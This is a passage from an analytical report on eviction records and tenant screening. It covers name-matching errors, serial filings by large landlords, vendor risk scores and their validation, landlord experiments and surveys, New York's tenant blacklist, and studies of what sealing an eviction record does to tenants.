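| Full name and birth date, if courts do not | 0 | Both her cases are missing |

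A model that counts cases would give Maria a different risk under each rule. Urban Institute's *Opening the “Black Box” of Tenant Screening* (2025) found that, in eviction and criminal records, people's overall risk profiles depended heavily on subjective decisions about which cases belonged to whom, especially when the data contained eviction filings. If a vendor also uses later filings as labels, a loose matching rule puts the same kind of error into the outcomes the model predicts. A man who shares his name with someone else could then have both a false history and a false outcome, and the false history would appear to predict the false outcome.

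Torres Rodríguez's *Data feminism to mitigate algorithmic harm in tenant screening* reports an earlier pilot by the same team, which used Pennsylvania court records from 2014 to 2024. Of the distinct combinations of name, birth date and zip code in those records, 7 percent had the same name as another combination but a different birth date. The figure measures how often matching by name alone could confuse two people, not how often vendors make that mistake. The CFPB found no definitive count of the industry's matching errors.

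There is better evidence that court records lack the details needed for careful matching. In 2018, after a legal settlement, the three national credit bureaus began to require a name, an address, and either a Social Security number or a birth date before adding a public record to a credit report. This requirement removed essentially all civil judgments and nearly half of tax liens from credit reports. Tenant screening vendors did not adopt the standard.

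*The Scarlet E* (Benfer, 2026) describes a family affected by a false match. Randy Dillard Sr. rented an apartment in the Bronx with a housing voucher. When the ceiling collapsed, the city's housing authority stopped its rent payments, and the landlord filed for eviction. Years later, landlords turned down every application from his son, Randy Jr., and Benfer attributes the rejections to automated name matching. Even a correct match can mislead, because landlords in many states can name everyone in the household in the filing, including children and others who may never have owed rent.

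### What the 22 percent counts

The best-known figure on the quality of these records comes from *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021). The researchers examined more than 3.6 million court records from 12 states (a total unrelated to the national count of 3.6 million filings) and found that, on average, 22 percent were ambiguous or gave a false picture of the tenant's history. Because that figure combines ambiguous records with false ones, it does not mean that more than a fifth of eviction records are wrong.

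The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020) distinguishes ambiguous records from false ones. Ambiguous records are either unresolved, meaning they have no outcome, or opaque, meaning nobody can interpret the outcome clearly. False records are either duplicates, where the same case appears more than once in the data, or serial filings, where a landlord has filed against the same tenant at the same property several times.

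A serial filing is a real court case, but Porton and colleagues count it as false because three filings at one address can look like three evictions when the tenant never moved. Combining serial filings requires deciding what to count, unlike removing a duplicate, which corrects a clear error.

Serial filings made up 4 percent of the records in Hawaii, 31 percent in Pennsylvania, 36 percent in Virginia and 43 percent in South Carolina. South Carolina had the highest overall share of ambiguous or false records, at 46.6 percent, and Connecticut had the lowest, at 7.4 percent. About nine in ten of South Carolina's ambiguous or false records were serial filings, so better data entry would have fixed little there.

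Correcting for all four problems lowered the states' eviction rates by 14 percent on average. In South Carolina, the rate fell from 21.3 percent in the raw files to 11.5 percent.

The CFPB's comparison of South Carolina with Nebraska, mentioned in the first section, is based on this study. But according to NLIHC, the researchers observed only that four states had no unresolved cases in their data. These states may have purged unresolved cases, withheld them from outsiders, or made sure every case was formally closed. The difference matters to tenants because a purged case disappears, while a closed one stays on file with an outcome.

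Porton and colleagues also found more inaccuracies in complicated cases, such as those with several tenants or lawyers, but the largest differences were between states. A model trained on national data may therefore partly learn how state courts keep records.

Outcomes can be hard to compare even when courts record them. More than half of eviction cases in Philadelphia ended in a withdrawal or a formal agreement, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Eviction Court Outcomes in Philadelphia Differ by Type of Landlord* (2022). In the Pennsylvania data that Torres Rodríguez used, 91 percent of landlord-tenant cases ended in a judgment for the landlord, and the other 9 percent were settled, withdrawn or decided for the tenant. The two datasets may cover different courts, or one may code an agreement as a judgment for the landlord. In either case, a model that treats a judgment for the landlord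 as a bad sign would learn from how the outcome was coded.

### Filing as a way to collect rent

Researchers building the Eviction Lab's national database noticed the same landlords suing the same people at the same addresses, sometimes over several years. They first thought the repeat filings might be errors. Leung, Hepburn and Desmond explain in *Serial Eviction Filings* (2020) that many landlords file to collect rent and late fees, with no plan to remove the tenant.

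Their study used 8.1 million court records from 2010 to 2016, covering 958 counties in 28 states. NLIHC's *State and Municipal Legal Barriers May Reduce Serial Eviction Filings* (2020) summarizes the design. After removing duplicates and commercial cases, the researchers linked cases that had the same tenant name and address. In 2014, 30.4 percent of the households that faced a filing faced at least two. The share was 56.3 percent in Delaware, 50.7 percent in Virginia and 46.7 percent in South Carolina. Because each of these households faced more than one filing, almost half of all filings in the sample were part of a series, according to *Serial Eviction Filing* (2021), the journal version.

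The researchers also interviewed 33 property managers and 10 lawyers and court officials in Charleston, South Carolina, and Mobile, Alabama, which have similar populations but very different rates of serial filing. Filing was cheap and quick in Charleston, and managers there used it to get the attention of tenants who were behind on rent, knowing that most could still pay. In Mobile, where filing cost more, managers made extra calls and visits or negotiated payment plans, and usually went to court only when they wanted the tenant out.

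Serial filing was less common in the counties with more legal barriers to eviction. The researchers looked at six barriers, including the filing fee and the time the process takes. Only a requirement to notify tenants before filing had a statistically significant link to fewer serial filings on its own.

Serial filing was most common in neighborhoods with mid-range rents. The researchers suggest that poorer tenants often can't pay the extra fees and richer ones usually pay on time. If so, a long list of filings may mean that a tenant pays late, while a tenant who stops paying altogether may leave after one filing.

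Leung and colleagues estimated that each filing also costs the tenant an average of $180, raising that month's housing costs by 20 percent. Their estimate combines the court's filing fee, which landlords often pass on to tenants, with a late fee of 10 percent of the typical local rent. The tenant then has less money for next month's rent, so one filing might help cause another even without a screening vendor.

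Public housing shows a similar pattern. In *No Safe Harbor*, Leung, Hepburn and colleagues (2023) found that public housing residents were about as likely to face a filing as similar private renters. But among those who had faced a filing, 46.8 percent of public housing residents faced repeated filings, compared with 28.4 percent of other renters. States with a lot of serial filing in private housing also tended to have a lot in public housing, which suggests that state rules and courts influence both.

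### Large landlords in Washington

The most detailed evidence on individual landlords comes from Washington, DC, where a team at Georgetown University and the University of Chicago analyzed 187,725 eviction filings from 2014 to 2019. Large landlords often split their buildings among many companies, which makes them look small in most cities' data. A 2018 law required such companies in Washington to disclose their owners, so the researchers could add up each owner's apartments.

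The study grouped filings into chains, each made up of all filings against one household at one address with no more than six months between consecutive filings. Of these chains, 68 percent contained a single filing, but 64 percent of all filings belonged to longer chains. Chains of seven or more filings were only 4 percent of chains but contained 22 percent of filings. A database that counts cases therefore gives a lot of weight to a small group of households.

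Large landlords were much more likely to file repeatedly. After adjusting for the building, the neighborhood, subsidies and the tenant's estimated race, the researchers put the chance of more than one filing in a chain at 17 percent for a landlord with one apartment and 49 percent for a landlord with 5,000. The chance that a chain would end with an officer removing the tenant fell from 15 percent for the smallest landlords to 8 percent for the largest. Households with the longest chains, of more than 17 filings, were about half as likely to be removed as households with only one filing.

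This fits the idea that large landlords use the court to collect rent, but it doesn't prove that landlord size causes the difference. Tenants of large landlords may differ in ways the data don't show. The researchers could check one such difference, monthly rent, in a 2018 sample, and accounting for it barely changed the results. They also could not identify tenants who moved out under pressure before an officer came.

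Among owners of apartment buildings, the 154 with the highest filing rates made more than half of the eviction filings but owned less than 13 percent of the apartments. Owners of about 18 percent of the apartments filed no eviction cases in six years, though some of their tenants probably paid late during that time.

In 2025, Hartley found similar concentration in both the Albuquerque and South Bend areas, where 100 buildings accounted for more than half of the filings. In Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio, serial filings made up 37.5 percent of cases at the 30 properties that filed most, according to Texas Housers' *When eviction becomes business as usual* (2026). One tenant there had a case every month for a year, and courts dismissed most of the 12.

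### Two tenants who are each late three times

Suppose Dana and Luis each pay their rent ten days late in March, June and October. Dana's landlord owns 2,000 apartments and files an eviction case whenever rent is a week overdue. Luis's landlord owns four apartments and phones him when rent is late. Both tenants always pay in full, and neither has to move. At the end of the year, court files show three cases for Dana and none for Luis. If a court transfers one of Dana's cases and the vendor counts it twice, the vendor's records show four cases for her.

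A model that counts past filings will rate Dana a greater risk than Luis. If both stay where they are and pay late again, Dana will get more filings and Luis won't. A developer who uses new filings as the label will conclude that the model ranked them correctly, although it has only detected that their landlords behave differently.

The ranking could fail if Dana and Luis moved. If their new landlord always filed, each would have three cases a year, and the model would have been wrong about Luis. If the new landlord never filed, neither would have any, and the model would have been wrong about Dana. Past filings may predict new ones partly because tenants stay with the same landlord or move between landlords with similar filing habits.

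The choice of label could even reverse how a model ranks tenants by risk. A model trained to predict filings would probably rate tenants with a very long list of past filings as higher risk. In Washington, a model trained to predict removals might rate the same tenants as lower risk, because the longest chains of filings were the least likely to end in removal.

### What a filing can tell a model

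There is a reasonable case for using eviction records. In Washington, DC, 93 percent of filings are for unpaid rent, according to *EvictionPrevention DC*, published by CLPHA, an association of public housing authorities. The Pew Charitable Trusts note that many landlords file only after giving tenants a chance to pay and trying other options. A tenant also generally has to fall behind repeatedly to accumulate a long series of filings. However, *How to Seal Eviction Records* (Dada and Duarte, 2022) argues that eviction records primarily reflect landlords' behavior and incentives, not tenants' behavior.

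The two views conflict less than they seem to. Most filings probably do follow a missed payment, so a filing is evidence that the tenant once fell behind. It is weaker evidence of fault, as the Dillards' case shows. The CFPB also points out that some courts let landlords file without showing how much the tenant owes. The absence of a filing is much less informative to a model, because either the tenant paid on time or the landlord didn't sue.

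In a hypothetical group of 1,000 tenants, half rent from a landlord who files for eviction whenever a tenant pays late, and half rent from one who never files. In each half, 100 tenants pay late. All 100 people in the court files paid late, compared with 100 of the 900 people without a record, or 11 percent. The record is therefore informative, but it misses half of the late payers. For tenants of the landlord who never files, a clean record provides no information, and their risk of paying late is still 20 percent.

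A better model could account for who the landlord was. Some property managers in Charleston said they filed against every tenant who was behind, so that nobody could accuse them of discrimination. In such a building, filings should track late payment closely, and it would be fair to compare two neighbors by their records. Comparing either of them with a tenant in Mobile would be misleading. A model could also count chains instead of cases, so that Dana's three late payments didn't look like three separate failed tenancies.

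Neither change would show how serious the problem was. In a file that contains only names, dates and an address, a case over rent that was ten days late looks the same as one over six months of unpaid rent. The rules on filing can also change. In 2022, Washington banned eviction filings against tenants who owed less than $600 in rent. A tenant who owed $500 could get a record in 2021 but not in 2023, and in a model retrained across those years, the effect of the law could appear as an improvement in tenants' behavior.

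A filing is also a poor measure of eviction. In about 95 percent of the Washington filings, no officer removed the tenant. Some of those tenants must have left under pressure, but the court files do not distinguish them from those who stayed after paying.

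## How do screening reports and blacklists affect landlords' decisions?

Landlords rarely read the court file behind an eviction record. They see a vendor's summary, and sometimes only a score or a recommendation, so their decisions depend partly on how the vendor summarizes the file.

### Knock-out rules and scores

A knock-out rule flags any applicant who fails a single test. According to the CFPB, some vendors let landlords set tests on income, employment, credit, criminal history or evictions. One vendor suggests denying or only conditionally approving applicants who earn less than three times the rent, have an open bankruptcy or have a verified unpaid eviction. Someone who earns $4,000 a month would fail the income test for a $1,500 apartment, even if she had never paid rent late.

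Screening rules can exclude people whose rent is fairly secure. *Tenant Screening Practices Can Unnecessarily Prevent Voucher Holders from Renting* (Colón-Bermúdez, 2025) describes a study of tenants with federal housing vouchers, which guarantee rent payments to the landlord. About 1 in 10 voucher holders who apply for a lease probably face a refusal or an extra hurdle because of criteria such as a minimum credit score.

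A score lets an applicant's strengths offset weaknesses. MyRental's *Scoring Model* combines credit data, past-due accounts, bankruptcies and eviction history into a number between 200 and 800. TransUnion's Resident Score runs from 350 to 850. RentSpree's *What is a Resident Score?* lists that score's weights as paying bills on time (30 percent), the share of available credit in use (26 percent), credit history (21 percent), available credit (13 percent) and recent credit inquiries (10 percent). These weights add up to 100 percent, so it is unclear how the score uses the rental data that RentSpree also mentions.

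Another reseller, AcuTraq, explains in *Resident Score* that the "evictions" in the score include all filings, so the score would count three evictions for Dana, the tenant in the last section who always paid ten days late. AcuTraq also says that most landlords want a score of at least 620, and a cutoff like that turns the score back into a knock-out rule.

### What counts as a bad tenancy

Definitions of a bad outcome differ even within one company. The TransUnion definition in the first section, which matches the one on the company's site for small landlords, counts repeated late payments. TransUnion's *Property Managers Gain Greater Predictive Power to Help Further Decrease Future Evictions*, which announced version 3.0 of the score, defines a bad outcome as an eviction or a tenant leaving with money owed within 12 months. SafeRent Solutions' *Predictive Scoring Model* covers unpaid rent,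 lease termination and damage to the property.

| Tenant | TransUnion, version 3.0 | TransUnion, small-landlord site | SafeRent Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays late four times, catches up and stays | Good | Bad | Probably good |
| Always pays on time but wrecks the kitchen | Good | Good | Bad |
| Stops paying and loses the apartment in month 14 | Good | Bad | Bad |

An eviction label also depends on how much nonpayment the landlord tolerates. In *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market*, Humphries, Nelson and colleagues (2024) studied payment ledgers from low-income rentals and found that missed payments were common, landlords often tolerated them, and tenants often recovered. Eviction labels therefore have the same weakness as the filings against Dana.

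### What the vendors' figures show

TransUnion (2016) analyzed nearly 200 properties and called earlier evictions and rent-related debts "highly predictive" of future evictions. Of the residents who were eventually evicted, 21.7 percent had an earlier eviction on record, compared with 5.5 percent of the others.

A landlord can't work out from these percentages alone how likely an applicant with an earlier eviction is to be evicted again, because that also depends on how common evictions are. The 2016 release doesn't give an overall rate. If it was 4 percent, the figure in the version 3.0 announcement, 40 of every 1,000 residents would be evicted, about 9 of them with an earlier eviction. About 53 of the other 960 would also have an earlier eviction. So 14 percent of residents with an earlier eviction would be evicted, compared with 3.3 percent of those without one.

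Tenants with an earlier eviction on record are about four times as likely to be evicted as those without one. But a landlord who refused everyone with such a record would avoid at most 9 of the 40 evictions and would turn away 53 people who would not have been evicted. Used alone, the record has a ranking accuracy (AUC) of about 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

Refusing everyone with a record can still save a landlord money. TransUnion put the average loss from an eviction at $3,500, so an extra risk of about 11 percentage points costs a landlord about $380 per tenant on average. That is about eight days' rent at $1,500 a month. A landlord with other applicants waiting might refuse people with records even knowing that most of them would be good tenants.

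The score is better at separating residents by eviction risk. TransUnion reported an eviction rate of 12.3 percent for scores from 350 to 449, 1.3 percent for scores from 550 to 649, and 0.2 percent for the highest scores. Even in the lowest group, almost 88 percent were not evicted. If scores still mean what they did in 2016, a cutoff of 620 falls in the 550 to 649 group, where about 1 in 80 residents was evicted.

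All of these figures describe people whom a landlord had accepted. Applicants with an earlier eviction who got an apartment may have had unusually good incomes or references, and the figures would then understate the risk for those who were rejected. If landlords charged them higher deposits, the extra expense could have strained their budgets and raised the rate. The data can't separate these effects.

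In 2022, the CFPB knew of no independent public validation of vendors' models. It also found, from a limited number of conversations, that property managers had not prioritized testing their criteria as long as a property's overall results stayed steady. One manager had too few apartments for a robust analysis.

Vendors have published their own results. RealPage's *AI Screening* compared its new model with its old one across 487 properties and 130,000 apartments, and valued the improvement at $39 per apartment per year. RealPage's *From “Ability to Pay” to “Willingness to Pay”* reports that the average balance owed per move-in fell by 10.2 percent. One large owner reported 38 percent fewer evictions and departures with unpaid rent than the year before, and savings of $1.1 million across 52,000 apartments, about $21 each.

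This is some evidence that the new model beats the old one. It doesn't show how much either adds to a simple income check, or how many rejected applicants would have paid. The year-on-year comparison also can't separate the model's effect from the effect of changes in the local economy.

TransUnion described version 3.0 of its resident score as "4% more predictive" than version 2 without naming a measure, so the number is hard to interpret. TransUnion's *TruVision Resident Score* claims that version 4.0 predicts risk better than earlier evictions do, but earlier evictions were a weak predictor, with an AUC of about 0.58.

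Outside research has tested other questions, and *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024), for example, forecasts eviction filings for properties rather than tenants. A model that used only past filings reached an AUC of 0.76, and adding neighborhood data raised it to 0.84. This supports the idea that filings recur at the same buildings and under the same owners, but it is little evidence of whether a vendor can identify risky applicants within a building.

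Wilder (2019) examined criminal records with four nonprofit landlords that own more than 10,000 affordable apartments in and around the Twin Cities. According to a summary from PPL, a Minnesota housing nonprofit, after two years misdemeanors had no significant effect on how a tenancy turned out, and after five years neither did felonies. Landlords can evidently test a screening criterion on their own tenants, though this study, too, covered only applicants the landlords had accepted.

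An Urban Institute report found no "clear evidence" that screening vendors' criteria predict rent payment. In its notes on the report, CDIA, the trade association for consumer reporting companies, asks whether it should study the question itself.

### An experiment with simulated reports

The scores can change what landlords do, whether or not they are accurate. *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) tested this with 209 people who described themselves as landlords, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each judged 25 invented screening reports, for a total of 5,225 decisions. They could accept the applicant, refuse, or accept only with a deposit of up to three months' rent.

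Every report had a "fair" credit score and no name. Five showed no record, ten showed a criminal record and ten showed an eviction record. Half of the eviction records were unresolved, dismissed or settled cases, and half were judgments for the landlord.

So's study varied the report format between landlords. Some learned only that a record existed, some saw the details of the case, and some saw a risk score of low, medium or high, with the details behind a link. For the scores, So assigned "medium" to filings and "high" to judgments rather than using a predictive model.

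So reports the results as odds ratios. Converted into acceptance rates, including acceptances with a deposit, they are as follows:

| What the landlord saw | No record | Filing without a judgment for the landlord | Judgment for the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Details of the case | 95% | 74% | 68% |
| Risk score, with details behind a link | 95% | 65% | 42% |

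An eviction record lowered acceptance in every report format, but most landlords still accepted an applicant with only a filing. The risk score made the largest difference for judgments, where acceptance was 42 percent with a score and 68 percent with the details alone. For filings, acceptance was 65 percent with a score and 74 percent with the details alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When So pooled eviction and criminal records, the score cut the odds of acceptance (acceptances divided by refusals) by a further 65 percent for medium-risk reports and 86 percent for high-risk ones, and both effects were significant.

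So interprets this as automation bias, meaning that people follow an automated judgment even when they have better information. That may be right, but the format with the score also put the details behind a link, so some landlords may have reacted to the score because they never opened the file. The scores always matched the seriousness of the record, so the experiment doesn't show what landlords would do if a score contradicted the details.

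The study by So also concludes that landlords confuse filings with executed evictions, because acceptance was similar for filings and judgments even when landlords could read the details. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. The difference between acceptance rates of 74 and 68 percent was not statistically significant, but the standard error is compatible with anything from no difference to a reduction of about 45 percent in the odds of acceptance. The more serious records were judgments, and none of them showed that an officer had removed the tenant.

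The landlords' written explanations are more persuasive. Of the landlords whose explanations So classified, about half (54) applied a blanket policy to eviction records, while 60 percent weighed the details of criminal records. One wrote, "I basically wouldn't rent to anyone with an eviction," regardless of the case's age or outcome. That landlord knew that cases end differently and didn't care. A guide to court terms in the report might help a landlord who confuses a filing with an eviction, but it would not change this one's mind.

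Among landlords who accepted applicants with a deposit, displaying a medium or high score raised the deposit by about 0.35 to 0.4 months' rent, or $530 to $600 on a $1,500 apartment. More than 40 renters answered a survey for ProPublica's *How Your Shadow Credit Score Could Decide Whether You Get an Apartment* (2022), and some said they had been asked for double or triple deposits because of a low score.

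Participants in the experiment faced no consequences for their choices, such as losing rent on an empty apartment, and they could not be verified as landlords. About 87 percent managed ten apartments or fewer. They also judged each report separately and could accept all 25 applicants, whereas a landlord with one apartment has to choose among them. A participant who accepted an applicant with a filing might still rank that applicant last of five, so a record could have a much larger effect in practice where housing is scarce.

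### What landlords report doing

Surveys come closer to real decisions but rely on landlords' own accounts. For *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), So and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed about 400 California landlords. About 37 percent said they followed the vendor's score or recommendation without further discretion, and 60 percent said they reviewed it. About 38 percent received only a score or a recommendation, so they had no underlying records to check.

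TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) added 100 landlords each in Georgia and North Carolina and found similar rates. Across the three states, 39 percent of landlords with one to four apartments followed recommendations without review, compared with 33 percent of the rest. This is contrary to So's expectation that large landlords would defer more because they need standard procedures. However, the gap is small, and a large company that follows a recommendation may be applying its own rules, which it built into the recommendation.

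In the same surveys, applicants with an eviction record were 84 percent more likely to report a denial. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the record, since people with eviction records may also have lower incomes or worse credit.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* drew on 253 responses from attorneys, advocates and counselors in April 2023. According to TechEquity, 54 percent said that private landlords rarely consider a tenant's extenuating circumstances, and 24 percent said that they never do. These respondents mostly meet tenants who have run into trouble, so they probably see more refusals than a random sample of applicants would.

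### New York's tenant blacklist

Court records are hard to remove from landlords' decisions once screening companies have them, as New York's experience shows. For years, the state's courts sold these companies an electronic feed of housing court cases that included tenants' names. The companies used it to build databases that became known as the tenant blacklist. Being sued by a landlord was enough to put a tenant on it, even if the tenant later won.

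In 2012, the courts removed names from the feed. The blacklist continued because the case files remained public, and companies could send workers to courthouses to copy the names by hand. This made each record more expensive to collect.

New York's Housing Stability and Tenant Protection Act of 2019 banned the sale of housing court data altogether. It also barred landlords from rejecting applicants because of a past or pending case against a landlord. If a landlord orders a screening report or checks court records and then rejects the applicant, the law presumes that the case was the reason, though the landlord can rebut this. The state attorney general can sue violators for $500 to $1,000 per violation.

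The act left most case files open, so records could still be collected by hand. A landlord can also point to an applicant's credit or income. Landlords generally don't have to disclose their exact reason for a refusal, according to So, and often just say they chose someone better qualified. Applicants would find this hard to challenge, since only 3 percent of the tenants in TechEquity's surveys could name the company that had screened them.

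The penalties are also low. If refusing an applicant with an earlier eviction saves a landlord about $380, as calculated above, a $1,000 fine removes the financial incentive only if the landlord expects to pay it for at least 38 percent of such refusals. For a $500 fine, the threshold is 76 percent. Legal fees and bad publicity would lower both thresholds, and many landlords obey the law without doing this calculation.

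### Tenants who stay out of court

A blacklist can change court records even if no landlord refuses anyone because of it. A New York tenant whose heating has failed can withhold rent and, if the landlord sues, ask the judge to reduce the debt because of the apartment's condition. But the lawsuit puts the tenant's name in the court files, so a tenant who fears the blacklist may keep paying for an unheated apartment or move out before the landlord sues.

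The evidence that blacklists deter tenants from going to court is mainly testimony. Tenants' lawyers and organizers in New York have long described people who gave up a good case to keep their names out of housing court. Earlier research cited by So suggests that landlords also value the record of a filing because it warns other landlords about the tenant. These accounts make tenants' fear credible, but they don't show how many tenants act on it.

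Court files can't show how often the blacklist deters tenants from going to court, because they don't include disputes that never got there. Comparing New York's filings before and after the 2019 act wouldn't isolate this effect either, because the pandemic's eviction bans soon cut filings for unrelated reasons. Researchers could instead survey tenants with serious repair problems and compare those who know about the blacklist with those who don't.

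A made-up example shows how such fear could change the data. Suppose landlords in a group of buildings sue 60 tenants a year, 30 who can't pay and 30 who are withholding rent over repairs. Then word of the blacklist spreads, and 22 of the 30 who would have withheld rent pay instead. The number of cases falls to 38, although no apartment is in better condition. The share of defendants who can't pay rises from 50 to 79 percent.

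A vendor that checked its data after this change would find that a housing court case had become a better sign of inability to pay. The blacklist would look more accurate because tenants who could pay, but would have been wrongly flagged, were avoiding court for fear of being listed.

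## Does a public eviction record bring about the trouble it is taken to predict?

Tenants with an eviction record are more likely than others to face eviction again, for at least three possible reasons. Landlords who see the record may turn them away, so that they end up in housing they can't afford. Losing a home may do lasting damage even if nobody reads the court file. Or the problem behind the first case, such as unsteady work, may continue. The record is a self-fulfilling prediction only if landlords' reactions to it cause some of the later trouble, and a tenant-screening vendor's data don't separate that cause from the other two.

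To isolate the effect of the record, researchers need to compare tenants whose eviction cases the next landlord can see with tenants whose cases are hidden. A temporary Illinois law created both groups. Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues (2025) used it in *The “Scarlet E”* to produce what they describe as the first causal estimates of the record's effect.

### Sealed until March, public from April

In May 2021, Illinois ordered its courts to seal eviction cases from the pandemic, which hid them from the public. The order covered residential cases filed from March 9, 2020, through March 31, 2022. Courts sealed the older cases retroactively, some after 14 months in public view, and the newer ones at filing. From April 1, 2022, new cases were public again by default, but the sealed ones stayed sealed.

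Sealed records are usually closed to researchers too. This law let researchers apply for access, and Liao and colleagues obtained both sealed and public files for Cook County, which includes Chicago.

The researchers first checked whether the sealing had worked. They searched by case number in the database of Record Information Services, a private company that compiles Illinois court records of the kind landlords get in a background check. They found more than 96 percent of the retroactively sealed cases, presumably because the company already had copies when the courts removed the cases from their own public database. They found only 0.4 percent of the cases that courts sealed at filing between December 2021 and March 2022. Once new filings were public, the share rose to 68 percent.

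The test covers one company in one state, and it shows which cases a landlord could have found but not whether any landlord read them. The test also searched by case number, which is easier than the name matching that vendors do, so a landlord would probably have found fewer of the public cases. But these limitations could not explain a difference as large as 96 percent versus 0.4 percent.

### What happened to the tenants

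For their main comparison, Liao and colleagues used cases from the four months before April 1, 2022, and the four months after. They traced tenants' moves with address histories from Infutor, a company that assembles them from sources such as phone bills, credit records and voter files. They could match only a quarter of the tenants, which left 1,813 with cases from the sealed period and 2,331 with cases from the public period.

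The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much each group's situation changed after the filing and subtracted the sealed group's change from the public group's. Landlords had sued everyone in both groups, so the effect of the lawsuit itself should cancel out, as should any lasting difference between the groups. The remainder is the effect of the public record, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that condition directly, but the groups followed similar trends in the year before the filing.

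A year after the filing, for example, 29.0 percent of the sealed group and 33.4 percent of the public group had moved at least once. The gap is 4.4 points, or 5.5 after adjusting for differences between the groups just before the filing.

| Outcome a year after the filing | Sealed group | Effect of the public period | Effect after removing seasonal patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had moved at least once | 29.0% | +5.5 points | +2.2 points (not significant) |
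| Had moved to another zip code | 23.8% | +5.7 points | +3.1 points (borderline) |
| Living doubled up | 18.8% | +3.1 points | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Poverty rate of the neighborhood | 14.7% | −0.6 points | −0.4 points (not significant) |

People live doubled up when they move in with friends or relatives because they can't afford or find a place of their own. The researchers inferred this from the address histories by looking for tenants who moved to an address where someone else had already lived for months and stayed on after the tenant arrived. The measure can't distinguish hardship from choice, so it would also count a tenant who moved in with a new partner.

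The last column of the table matters because the sealed cases date from December to March and the public ones from April to July. Liao and colleagues suggest that tenants can move more easily in the warmer months, when more leases end and many people have just received a tax refund. To measure this seasonal pattern, they made the same comparison for cases from 2016 to 2018, when no sealing rule changed in April. Tenants with spring and summer cases moved more in those years too. Subtracting that difference removes more than half of the estimated effect on moving and on doubling up.

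The adjusted estimates are also imprecise. For moving, they are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of 5.5. Liao and colleagues argue that the seasons don't fully account for their results, especially in the first months. Their best evidence is the effect on moves to another zip code, which is 3.0 points after six months and still significant. But the commonly quoted figures of 5.5 and 3.1 points could easily be twice the true effects.

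The pandemic adds other problems. The sample begins about two months after Illinois's eviction ban ended, so for many tenants the ban covered part of the year before the filing. Controlling for the ban made little difference to the results. But tenants in the public group lived in less poor neighborhoods than tenants sued in 2016 to 2018, and 33 percent of them moved within a year, compared with 22 percent of the earlier tenants. The seasonal pattern from before the pandemic may therefore not have held in 2022, and the 2022 results may not apply to ordinary years.

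Liao and colleagues also compared cases from just before and just after April 1 to avoid the seasonal problem. But large landlords tend to file in bulk at the start of each month, against everyone who hasn't paid, and the early April cases came from neighborhoods with a poverty rate about 3 percentage points higher than those from late March. This comparison also suggests that tenants with public cases moved more, but the researchers trust it less.

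They found little sign that landlords delayed cases until April so that the record would be public. Some earlier research suggests that landlords value the record as a warning to other landlords. If so, they apparently didn't value it enough to wait a few weeks.

### Which results look like blacklisting

Benfer argues that a single eviction filing severely and persistently restricts a tenant's future housing options. Liao and colleagues conclude that the effects are "much more modest and nuanced" than advocates and the press suggest. Their results only partly fit the blacklisting account.

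Doubling up best fits the idea that the record itself causes harm, because a tenant whom landlords keep refusing can still move in with a sister, who won't order a screening report. This effect faded more slowly than the effect on moving, although it was no longer statistically significant after two years. The results were similar for tenants who received a court order to leave and for those who didn't, as one would expect if landlords react to the filing and ignore how the case ended, as many did in So's experiment with simulated reports.

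The increase in moving is harder to interpret. Refusals should make moving more difficult, so blacklisting could just as well have kept tenants where they were. Liao and colleagues suggest that tenants with a public record give up sooner on finding their own place and move in with someone, while tenants with a sealed record stay where they are and keep looking. That is plausible, but the researchers had no data on applications or refusals to test it.

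Tenants with public cases also ended up in slightly less poor neighborhoods, the opposite of the usual expected effect of blacklisting. This seems to be because some moved in with other households, such as relatives, who may live in areas where the tenant couldn't afford to rent. A tenant in a less poor neighborhood could therefore be staying temporarily in someone else's home.

The researchers found no detectable effect on the use of homelessness services in Chicago. By 9 to 11 months after the filing, 1.5 percent of the sealed group had used a shelter, and a public record raised that rate by an estimated 0.1 percentage points. The researchers call this a precise null, which is fair in percentage points, but the margin of error extends to an increase of about 0.7 points, nearly half the sealed group's rate. The data also leave out people who never contact a service, such as someone sleeping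 in a car.

The results on credit are inconclusive. Liao and colleagues lacked consistent credit data from before the filings, so they had to rely on the comparison around April 1. Two years after the filing, they couldn't rule out that a public record cut access to credit cards and similar borrowing by 35 percent or raised debts in collection by 70 percent, but they also couldn't rule out that it had no effect on either.

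The study may understate the effect of a first eviction record. About a third of the public cases were missing from the database, so a landlord searching it would have found nothing on some tenants in the public group. If a record matters only when it is in that database, the effect on moving would be about 8 points for each visible case instead of 5.5. Many tenants in the sealed group must also have had older cases that were still public, and sealing the latest case does little for a tenant with others on file. In *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (2022), Collinson, Humphries and colleagues found that about a third of the tenants they studied in Cook County's housing court had faced an earlier case.

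### The effect of an eviction order

Collinson and colleagues studied a later stage, the court order that requires a tenant to leave, using records from Cook County for 2000 to 2016 and New York City for 2007 to 2016. Every tenant in their data had already faced a filing, so comparing those who received an order with those who didn't cancels out the effect of the filing. But the order also adds a judgment to the tenant's public record, so their results include some effect of the record along with the effect of losing the home.

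Simply comparing tenants who receive an eviction order with those who don't would be misleading because the first group was already doing worse. Their quarterly earnings fell by $340 in the year before the filing, compared with $157 for the other tenants. The researchers therefore relied on the fact that a computer assigns cases to courtrooms at random, and some judges order more evictions than others. In Cook County, a judge near the strict end issued orders in about 7 more cases out of every 100 than a judge near the lenient end. The two judges' tenants should otherwise be alike, so any difference in how they fared afterward comes from the orders.

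For tenants whose case could have gone either way, an eviction order raised the chance of being at a new address a year later by 8.2 percentage points, from 29.2 percent. It also raised the chance of staying in an emergency shelter by 3.4 points, from 0.9 percent. Quarterly earnings fell by $323 in the first year and $613 in the second. Hospital visits, measured only in New York, rose by 29 percent in the first year. Tenants did not end up in noticeably poorer neighborhoods.

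The contrast with the Illinois study is clearest for homelessness. An eviction order increases shelter use, but making a filing public has no detectable effect on it. The two studies cover different years and kinds of tenants, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, tenants seem to suffer more from losing a home than from having the case made public, at least in the first two years.

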